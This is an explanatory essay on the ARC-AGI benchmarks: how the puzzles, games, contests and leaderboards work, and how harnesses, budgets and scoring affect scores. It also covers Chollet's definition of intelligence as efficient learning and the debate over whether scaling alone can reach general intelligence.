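# Benchmark design for testing claims about progress toward general intelligence

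## What a benchmark score is and how these contests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks cover one skill, such as fixing bugs in software. A few are meant to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system with the full breadth of human mental ability. Some people conclude that AGI is close when scores on these benchmarks jump, while others conclude from years of low scores that scaling, the practice of improving models by adding data and computing power with little change of method, has reached its limit.

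The best-documented benchmark of this kind is ARC-AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet published it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now in its third version. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, maintains the benchmark and runs yearly contests on it. The 2026 contests have $2 million in prizes.

### Training, testing and two kinds of scaling

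A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model does well on a set of examples, the training data. Developers then try the model on test data, which they kept out of training. Someone building a program to tell cats from dogs might train it on 10,000 labelled photographs and test it on 1,000 others. Without that separation the result means little, because a model can memorise every photograph it was trained on and still fail on new ones, a problem researchers call overfitting. The separation is hard to maintain for language models because companies train them on much of the public internet, so any test posted online may end up in the training data. Benchmark designers keep tasks private for that reason.

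A language model's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Here, "base model" means a model that answers directly. Given 17 × 24, it produces only a number, which may be wrong. A reasoning model is trained further to write out steps before it answers. For the same problem, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408.

Developers can therefore scale in two places. Pretraining scaling means using a bigger model, more text and more chips in that first stage. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach to AGI research from 2019 to 2024. Test-time compute is the computing power a system uses while answering, and a company can raise it without retraining anything, for instance by letting the model reason for longer. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that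 on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, used 138,000. They add that the extra length is not always necessary. Either kind of scaling could slow down while the other continued, so a claim that "scaling" has stalled is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind.

### The puzzles and the games

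ARC-AGI-1 and its successor ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, share a format. Each task gives a few worked examples, typically three, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. Grids are at most 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models usually receive as digits. The solver must work out the rule that turns input into output, then apply it to one or more test inputs, with two attempts at each. An attempt counts only if the whole grid is right.

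Here is the first worked example of an invented task in the same style:

```
input            output
2 0 0 0 0 0      2 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 5 5 5 5      0 0 5 5 5 5
0 0 5 0 0 5      0 0 5 2 2 5
0 0 5 5 5 5      0 0 5 5 5 5
0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0
```

In this puzzle, 0 is the black background, 5 is grey and 2 is red. The first example shows a grey outline beside a single red cell, and in the output the outline is filled with red. The second has a taller outline and a blue cell, and the outline is filled with blue. The third has two outlines, one with a gap in its wall, and only the closed one is filled. The test input has a green cell and three outlines, one of them with a gap. A solver who has worked out the rule fills the two closed outlines with green. A solver who settled on a rule after the second example fills all three and gets no credit for that attempt, although most of the cells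 are correct.

Like most of the real tasks, the invented puzzle requires little beyond the concepts of inside, outside and same colour. The designers restrict the tasks to what psychologists call core knowledge (objects, simple geometry, small numbers), which Chollet and colleagues say children acquire before about the age of four. Training on a large amount of text should therefore give a system no advantage. Each task also follows its own rule. Both choices come from Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

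ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules harder, often by combining several steps that depend on one another. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to work on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task. The foundation kept an ARC-AGI-2 task only if at least two members of the public had solved it. The benchmark has 120 semi-private tasks, which the foundation withholds from the public but sends to companies' models over the internet. Another 120 are fully private and stay on the contest's own machines and with a few trusted partners. Chollet and colleagues list 400 public training tasks, carried over from ARC-AGI-1, whereas the online guide *Navigating ARC-AGI* lists about 1,000 for training and 120 more for evaluation. The larger count better fits the ratio the foundation gives elsewhere, roughly ten public tasks to one private task.

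A grid puzzle fits into a single message to a model, but longer tasks need a harness, which is software that gives the model the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. A harness can change results even on puzzles. The company Poetiq wrote one that puts Gemini 3 Pro through repeated rounds of checking and revision. It raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without any retraining, and Chollet and colleagues confirmed the gain in their own test. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

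ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. There are no instructions. At launch the foundation gave models a prompt of five short sentences, beginning "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player has to discover everything else. In a made-up example, a player might press keys and find that one block moves, that grey cells stop it and that touching a certain tile changes its colour. The level might end when the block reaches a frame of the matching colour. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who were also playing for the first time.

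There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. So it is unclear what a gap between a system's public and hidden scores would mean.

### The contest and the leaderboard

The foundation produces scores in two ways, which news reports often conflate. One is the prize contest, which it holds on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants upload a notebook, a file of code that Kaggle's machines run from start to finish to answer tasks hidden from the entrants. The machines have no internet connection, so entrants cannot use models that companies offer only as online services, such as GPT and Claude. They can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run offline,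 or train a small model of their own.

All entries run on the same hardware. In 2025 each entry ran on four Nvidia L4 chips, an allowance that ARC Prize valued at about $50. The 2026 games track uses a larger chip, but computing resources are still limited. The foundation's sample entry, in ARC Prize's *gpt oss kaggle*, runs an open-weight model. Its suggested settings allow 50 actions per game and keep only the last two steps of play in the model's context, because descriptions of the grid quickly fill it. The guide recommends calling the model selectively, since it runs slowly on that machine.

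During the 2025 contest, the public standings showed scores on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize used the fully private set only once, after entries had closed. This guards against teams using repeated submissions to adjust their code to whatever raises their score. The 1,455 teams in 2025 submitted about ten entries each. Teams also had to publish their code before they learned their final score, so anyone can inspect and rerun a winning system. ARC Prize kept that rule for 2026.

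The other route is the verified leaderboard, where the foundation tests commercial models over the internet. It uses the semi-private set and asks companies to agree not to keep the data. By default, the models get no extra tools such as web search or code execution. ARC Prize's policy allows a single run, with no averaging, and caps the cost at $10,000, though the foundation has published runs that cost several times as much. To qualify, a commercial service must bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that many paying customers has reasons to build a model that is good at more than ARC-AGI. Some AI companies donate to the foundation, which says donors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over testing. A separate community leaderboard takes self-reported results, which the foundation does not normally verify.

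A contest score measures how well a team can do on a small budget with a system built for this one benchmark and fully open to inspection. A leaderboard score measures how well a general product does on tasks its makers supposedly did not prepare for, but outsiders cannot examine the model or its training data. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported 24% at $0.20 a task for the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 and 37.6% at $2.20 for the best commercial model. The commercial model cost eleven times as much per task, the contest entry was built for the benchmark, and the two were tested on different hidden tasks, so the gap between their scores does not measure the distance between open and commercial AI.

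### From a score to a claim

People usually quote a benchmark score as a property of a model. It is a joint result of the model, the harness, the budget, the sample of tasks and the scoring rule. In September 2026 the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all twelve results, shown here with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

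| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| high | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |

The model, the games and the scoring formula are the same throughout. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. That difference alone raises the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort greatly affects the score with the Standard harness but hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. More effort also mostly made the runs cheaper,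 presumably because a model that plays well needs fewer turns. Oddly, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, but each setting was run only once, so it is hard to tell how much of that is chance.

Readers may never learn which harness produced a score. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, a later version, at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but has no column for the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model scored 70.3% with the Standard harness.

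A score is uncertain partly because it comes from a sample of tasks. If we treat the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error for a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at one half and *n* at 120, that is about 4.6 percentage points, so the model's score on the whole pool could plausibly be 9 points higher or lower. Comparisons between two models on the same tasks are somewhat more certain, because the models tend to fail the same tasks. The score also depends on the scoring rule. In the invented puzzle, a rule that gave credit for each correct cell would have given the solver who filled all three outlines almost as high a score as the one who understood the gap.

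Scores are still useful, but a claim about general intelligence needs an argument connecting the score to the conclusion. Someone who takes Astra's 99.9% as a sign that AGI is near has to argue that the score reflects the model more than the software around it, and that the games were new to the model, with no close imitations in its training. They also have to argue that skill at working out small games carries over to other kinds of problems, and that this skill is a large part of general intelligence. Someone who takes a low score as proof that scaling has stalled needs an equally long argument, which must first rule out the harness and the budget as the cause. Most of the disagreement over ARC-AGI is about construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that its games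 have deterministic rules and definite goals, and that much of the real world has neither.

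## The case that intelligence is efficient learning and scaling alone falls short of it

The ARC Prize Foundation takes its account of what its benchmark measures from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). Chollet argued that AI researchers kept measuring skill at particular tasks, when intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. On that view, a company can make its models more skilled by scaling them up without making them much more intelligent, and most tests would not show the difference.

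### Two ways to buy skill

Chess is Chollet's main example. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities that people use in chess, such as planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a machine would need them too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through possible moves, and its builders learned little beyond how to make a chess program. We can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess because the person had to learn the game, but we can't infer it from skill that engineers built into a program.

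Chollet describes how developers can "buy" skill with prior knowledge or with data. If an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as code, the code will pass the test, but the only intelligence involved was the engineer's. An example of buying skill with data is a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations with the right move for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough entries, it could play any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited practice data, but it would be useless at anything else. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could only play a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

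Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 resembled that lookup table, because more data widened the range of situations they could handle but did not help them outside it. He allowed that later methods built on deep learning might generalise better, but argued that high skill at a task known in advance could not demonstrate generalisation.

### The definition

Roughly, a system is more intelligent the less prior knowledge and experience it needs to become skilled at a range of tasks, with more credit where the training examples left more to work out. The formula is:

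```
I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]
```

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and w is the value the test's designer places on solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of examples, attempts and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that reaches θ half the time earns about half the credit.

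The remaining terms rest on algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity. Chollet also uses a relative version, the length of the shortest program that produces one string when it has another to work from. If we call the shortest program that solves the task the solution, the terms are:

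- Priors (P) are the share of the solution's information that the system already holds before training.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up and divided by the length of the solution. Repeating something the system has already learned adds nothing. Repeating something it failed to absorb the first time counts again.
- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that is still missing given the system's starting state and the shortest program that gets all the training examples right. Chollet's wording calls it the share those two "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.

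He illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 has the label False and 0.15 has the label True. The shortest program that fits is "True if greater than zero", but it mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is True. A longer program, which stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one, labels it correctly. The shortest program that fits past examples can discard information a learner will need later, and generalisation difficulty measures how much of that information is missing.

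Suppose, with invented numbers, that two learners attempt a grid puzzle whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Both always solve it in the end, and w and θ are 1, so only the fraction matters. Learner A starts with general knowledge of shapes and colours, which supplies 200 of the bits. Learner B starts with 900 because its developers trained it on thousands of similar puzzles. Each learns the remaining bits from the examples the first time it sees them.

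| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bits still missing after the simplest fit to the examples | 500 | 50 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The learners end up equally skilled, but A scores ten times as high, entirely because of GD. A learner that ends up with the whole solution must get all 1,000 bits from priors or experience, so P and E add up to at least 1. B's drilling lowers its score because it leaves so little to work out. Slow learning lowers a score by raising E. If A had absorbed only half of its missing 800 bits the first time and the rest on a repeat, its experience would be 800 + 400 = 1,200 bits, and its score would be 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.2), or about 0.36.

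Size alone barely lowers a system's score under this formula. If a model was trained on the whole internet, the French history in its training data lowers its score very little when the task is a grid puzzle, because only knowledge relevant to the task counts as a prior. Training that already covers the task lowers the score much more.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given string. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research and says that others may be equally valid. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That position seems reasonable, since the case against judging AI by skill alone doesn't depend on the stronger claim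 that intelligence is only efficient learning.

### The rules for a test

Since a benchmark cannot calculate a system's priors and experience, Chollet proposes limiting them by design, so that the share of tasks solved can stand in for efficiency. The tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the system, because a developer who has seen a task can build in the answer. Designers should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate endless training data, list the prior knowledge that the test assumes, and keep that knowledge close to what people are born with. For Chollet that means core knowledge, which he says also includes the expectation that some things are agents with goals. He doesn't try to control for people's inborn ways of learning, since those are part of what the test is meant to measure.

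For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation turned these rules into checks. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games contain no letters, numerals or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". To check novelty, the designers compare program lengths. They treat two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

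The best-known rule is that tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI. Chollet uses people as the reference because he doesn't believe in a universal intelligence. Human thinking is broad but specialised, much as an athlete's body can run, swim and climb but can't survive on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. A test therefore has to specify a range of tasks, and people care about the human range.

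Easy tasks also make failures more informative. If untrained people can solve a puzzle in minutes, a model's failure can't be due to missing expert knowledge. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it contrasted such puzzles with benchmarks that require more than doctoral-level expertise, and said its tasks exposed weaknesses that scaling alone does not remove. But if a company trains a model on close imitations of the puzzles, the model gains prior knowledge that outsiders can't see, and its score again measures skill rather than learning efficiency.

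### The 2024 claim and the unclaimed prize

ARC Prize (2024) announced its first contest on 11 June with the line "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." It argued that language models memorise patterns, including patterns of reasoning, and apply them to similar cases, so more scale would not enable them to learn new skills. It said that would take new architectures or algorithms that let a system learn while it is being used, as people do. This went further than Chollet's 2019 paper, which had left open the possibility that scaling could be enough.

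The main evidence was the benchmark's history. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 was 20% in 2020 and 34% in mid-2024. *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper from the foundation, reports that developers scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold over roughly the same period. Scores on other benchmarks rose from low to human level in that time. The announcement also cited secrecy as a cause of the stalled progress. It said that since GPT-4, leading companies had stopped publishing their methods while telling everyone that scale was enough, which discouraged outsiders from trying anything else. In *The ARC Prize*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Knoop, the host disagreed that progress had stalled.

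The prize was partly a way to attract new ideas, but the foundation also presented it as a test. ARC Prize's *3 month update* (2024) describes the contest as starting from the hypothesis that AGI needs new ideas and offering more than $1 million to anyone who could prove it wrong. Nobody had won by September, so the foundation raised the Grand Prize to $600,000. By then the best score had risen from 34% to 46%. No team reached the required 85% in 2024 or 2025.

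The reasoning is that if existing methods were enough, someone would have used them to win the prize. How strongly an unclaimed prize supports this depends on how likely it was to go unclaimed even if scaling is enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 95% chance that nobody wins if AGI needs new ideas. If anyone may enter with any system, suppose the chance of no winner is only 20% if scaling is enough. Someone who began at even odds should then move to about 83% in favour of new ideas. If the rules exclude the largest models, and that 20% becomes 90%, the same person should move only to about 51%. The actual contest is much closer to the second case, because entrants can't use the large commercial models that a believer in scaling would expect to succeed.

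ARC Prize's publication rule weakens the inference further, since a company with a method worth billions would have little reason to reveal it for $600,000. In 2024, a team called MindsAI got the highest score, 55.5%, but did not release its code, so under the rule the foundation's later history of the contests gives 53.5% as that year's result.

By the end of 2026 there was a direct counterexample. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports that the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed and that the best contest entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Three months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on the semi-private games using OpenAI's own memory features. The contest's hidden games are different, but a lack of AI that can play such games is plainly not why the prize went unclaimed.

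A prize win is also hard to interpret. The ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize went to Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian nonprofit project. Chen's system scored 91.25% offline using open-source AI, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Entrants may build on open-weight models that companies produced by scaling, so a win can reflect a new idea, a better starting model or both.

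The better evidence for the 2024 claim came from testing large models outside the contest. Base models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 regardless of size, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest ones still did poorly in March 2026. These results support a claim about scaling pretraining much more strongly than one about scaling in general.

### How the position changed

The June 2024 announcement said that language models "are not actually reasoning". OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first prominent reasoning models, appeared within months, and the foundation revised its view. It now credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, which is psychologists' term for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) ranked them alongside the invention of language models.

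The foundation regards this as support for its original argument, with some justification, because it had asked for systems that adapt while in use and reasoning models arguably do. Yet the foundation itself calls test-time compute a second scaling paradigm in its paper, and companies have since raised scores partly by using more of it. Whether o3 confirmed or refuted the 2024 claim depends on whether long reasoning counts as a new idea or as more computing power, a distinction the announcement did not define.

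In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the accuracy gap on the grid puzzles was now mainly a matter of engineering, but closing the efficiency gap still required fundamental science and new ideas. They argued that reasoning models can master a field when their training data covers it well and answers can be checked reliably, whereas people are less bound to prior knowledge of the field. Someone therefore has to supply the data and checks for each new field. This extends to reasoning models the 2019 argument that a system can gain skill from large amounts of training data without being more intelligent.

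The top contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91.25% within eleven months, and four teams passed 85%. That fits the prediction about accuracy, but the prediction about efficiency looks shakier, because the contest's hardware limits cap the cost of an entry and the four teams scored well within them. They may have found some of the new ideas the foundation wanted, and their code is public, so researchers can check. It's also possible that they achieved this efficiency through engineering instead. Chollet's formula, however, measures efficiency in terms of information rather than cost, and he listed efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as separate measures that researchers might add.

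ARC-AGI-3 came closer to the definition by counting actions, a rough measure of how much experience a player needs. Before the release, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. With OpenAI's memory features on and at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong for frontier models, which play about as efficiently as people once they work out the rules. In Chollet's terms, counting actions accounts for experience but not priors. Astra learned the games more efficiently than the human players if they were equally new to both, but it may be closer to learner B in the table if its training included a great many similar games. Outsiders can't tell which is true because they can't see the training data.

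The foundation still holds that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence" (ARC Prize home page), but it now regards a different ability as missing. ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, is meant to test what the foundation calls the invention gap, using tasks that require a new idea and not just the use of known ones. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), which presents a system for these puzzles, describes the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation. According to Faisal, the foundation thinks AI has shown that it can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Unless the designers find a very modest kind of invention to test, ARC-AGI-4 will be hard to reconcile with the rule that tasks should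 be easy for people, because most people can work out a small game in minutes but few produce new ideas on demand. Scoring will also be difficult, since a good new idea may not match any answer the designers wrote down.

### Whether a moving target can be missed

In December 2024 Chollet said people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation adopted this as its working definition, and it releases a new version of the benchmark when AI catches up with the old one. The obvious objection is that no result could count against the foundation's view, because it can take failure as evidence that AGI is far off and respond to success with a harder test.

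AI researchers have had this argument for decades. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet argued in 2019 that the critics had been right, because skill at any single task never demonstrated intelligence in a machine. In his view, they weren't moving the goalposts when they said so after the machine won. The foundation now says that the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people. That gap by definition changes as AI improves, so tasks that AI has already mastered can't measure it.

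That answer works for the claim that a gap exists. Under Chollet's criterion, that claim fails if the designers run out of tasks. They can never be sure they have run out, but there should be signs beforehand, such as new versions lasting less and less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score went from below 1% to 99.9% in six months. Some of that speed may come more from increased attention than from ability, since four leading companies began reporting ARC-AGI scores in 2025 and few had cared about the benchmark before. Still, anyone who accepts the criterion should count the trend as evidence that AGI is getting closer.

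The answer does not work for the claim that scaling alone cannot close the gap. That claim was a prediction about particular methods, and if those methods solved the old benchmark, releasing a new one doesn't make the prediction correct. Each time a model solves a version, the foundation would have to show that something other than scale made the difference. For ARC-AGI-1, it can point to the switch from base models to reasoning models. But the model that succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 is a commercial product, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its success came from new methods and how much from scaling the old ones.

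## The case that low scores reflect the test's restrictions

Other researchers think that scaling still works and that a low score often reflects a small budget, an awkward input format or a poor test setup. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the best-known evidence for this view in June 2024, within about a week of the prize launch. OpenAI made a similar argument about ARC-AGI-3 two years later.

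### Thousands of programs per puzzle

At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o did badly when researchers simply asked it for the answer. It solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks and 5% of the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Greenblatt had the same model write programs instead. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, describes the steps:

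1. A prompt of about 30,000 tokens gave GPT-4o each grid as an image and in several text versions, and described the differences between grids. It told the model to reason about the rule and then write a Python program to apply it. Greenblatt also included several examples of such reasoning that he had written by hand.
2. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each task.
3. Greenblatt's method picked the 12 most promising and showed GPT-4o how their output on the worked examples differed from the correct output. The model wrote about 3,000 revised programs in response.
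4. The programs that got the worked examples right then "voted" on the test input, which produced three answers.

In the invented puzzle with the coloured outlines, a program that fills every outline would pass the first two examples but fail the third, where one outline has a gap. The software can catch that mistake without human help. Each check takes so little computation that the method can still work when it makes thousands of bad guesses.

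Greenblatt tried it on 100 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, chosen at random, and got about 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. An announcement on X compared this with the record of 34%, but that record was for the private tasks, which are harder. ARC Prize later verified scores of 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones, using 2,048 programs per task. The winning program from the 2020 contest scored 39% on the public tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones, so Greenblatt's method transferred unusually well to tasks that were not online.

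The result could not count for the prize because GPT-4o is only available over the internet, which contest entries can't use, and the method took longer than the 12 hours allowed. ARC Prize (2024) said it banned internet access to reduce cheating and contamination, and limited computing power because a brute-force search could otherwise pass the test.

### How the score grew with more programs

Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs raised accuracy by about the same number of points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that reaching the prize threshold this way would take more than 100 million programs per task. Going from 43% to 85% would then take 15 to 16 doublings, at about 2.7 points each.

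A simple model shows why progress might follow this pattern. If each program has a probability *q* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*:

| Chance that one program is right | Chance with 2,048 programs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 87% |

If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly over these levels of difficulty, each doubling makes a similar number of new tasks solvable.

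The same arithmetic supports one of the better arguments for scaling. Suppose a new model raises the chance of success on a task from one in a million to one in a thousand. With a single attempt, its score stays close to zero, even though it is a thousand times more likely to succeed. Base models could therefore have been improving at these puzzles for years while their scores barely moved. Greenblatt's result doesn't prove that they were. But his software would have been useless with a model that couldn't write working code, so the scaling that produced GPT-4o contributed to his result.

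### Whether guided search is a new idea

Chollet replies that using a language model to guide a search through programs is a new idea, not plain scaling. He suggested this approach to ARC when he released it in 2019, and *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) lists Greenblatt's work as an example of it. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) compares the combination to human chess. A player's intuition suggests a few promising moves, and the player then calculates only those. Deep learning provides something like intuition, while search provides exact, step-by-step checking. On this account, GPT-4o's jump from 5% to 43% supports Chollet, because the model did much better once someone added the missing search.

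But the foundation also played down the result as brute force. It pointed out that simple search without AI could solve about half of ARC-AGI-1, and that people consider only a handful of possible rules. Mitchell also doubted that Greenblatt's method involved any abstraction, since people who are better at abstraction need to search less.

The two replies are compatible only if GPT-4o guided the search poorly, and some evidence suggests it did. Chollet and colleagues reported that searches guided by language models did not clearly beat unguided ones in 2024, with both scoring in the 40% range. But the unguided programs relied on sets of grid operations people designed for these puzzles, whereas GPT-4o wrote in ordinary Python.

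Greenblatt's experiment supports Chollet's claim that making base models bigger was not enough, but it casts some doubt on the claim that progress toward AGI had stalled. In October 2024 Knoop said the missing piece was likely something big, and maybe "as fundamental as deep learning itself". Greenblatt had built a partial substitute in about a week, without changing the model. In December, after o3 passed 85% on the semi-private tasks, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) argued that nobody could have got such results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. Chollet suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, though he acknowledged that this was speculation. If he was right, o3 did depend on a new idea, but companies were able to add it to their existing models within months.

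### A score as a lower bound

Since a score depends on the harness and the budget, it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do at that kind of task, leaving aside luck and leaked answers:

```
ability(model) = highest score(model, harness, budget)
                 over all fair harnesses and budgets
```

GPT-4o's 5% correctly measured one setup but was a poor estimate of this maximum. The same was true of the 14% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored when asked directly. Berman's program-writing method raised the semi-private score to 53.6%, and in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman wondered whether such models already had the necessary intelligence. The definition includes the word "fair" because a harness that contained the answers would give any model a perfect score. Much of the disagreement is about which harnesses and budgets are fair.

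People also take these tests with full use of their sight and memory, whereas models usually have to read the grids as digits. Knoop and Chollet call it a misconception that ARC is a visual benchmark, and regard it as a programming problem about arrays of numbers. The digits contain all the information in the grids, but a list of pixel values also contains all the information in a photograph, and no person could recognise the photograph from that list. Giving people the digits too would make the comparison fairer.

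The case is stronger for memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, the record of its oldest moves. A person who forgot their plan after each turn would also play badly. When OpenAI turned on memory settings like the ones Astra later used, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

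Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, defended the plain setup in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said the foundation didn't want to put human intelligence into a harness, because it wasn't trying to get the highest possible score out of a model. That is a good reason to leave out advice about the games, but not to discard the model's own reasoning.

### Hard mathematics and simple games

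OpenAI began its investigation because Sol's results seemed inconsistent. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks that stay connected when any single link is removed. According to the conjecture, every such network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Yet the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, which people can work out without any training.

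Models' stronger performance in mathematical research than in exploring a strange game counts against the test only if the research requires the abilities needed to explore the game. The difference also fits Chollet's view that reasoning models do best where training data is plentiful and answers are easy to check.

OpenAI's other examples are more relevant. Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. These results show that it could keep a plan going through a long game. They are weaker evidence that it could work out unknown rules, because *Pokémon* guides are widely available online and *Slay the Spire 2* is a sequel to a popular game.

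The best evidence comes from testing the same model with a different setup. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by Alberto, discusses the foundation's analysis, according to which Sol almost always understood how a game worked but then failed to turn that understanding into a plan. The foundation attributed this to Sol's reasoning, while Alberto suspected memory and thought better software might be enough to raise the score to 50%. OpenAI's experiment suggests that both were partly right. Restoring the memory nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, but it still fell well short of full marks. Astra achieved a near-perfect score on the semi-private games only two months later, with similar memory features. The two results come from different sets of games, but the gap is so large that Sol's remaining failures probably reflected a weakness in the model.

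### What should count as a real failure

No result could refute the view that low scores reflect the test's restrictions if its holders can blame every failure on the setup. Chollet is open to a similar complaint about success. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and added that if one did, people would have to look at how it was done. It is reasonable to question the setup after a failure or the method after a success, as long as each side says in advance what it would accept.

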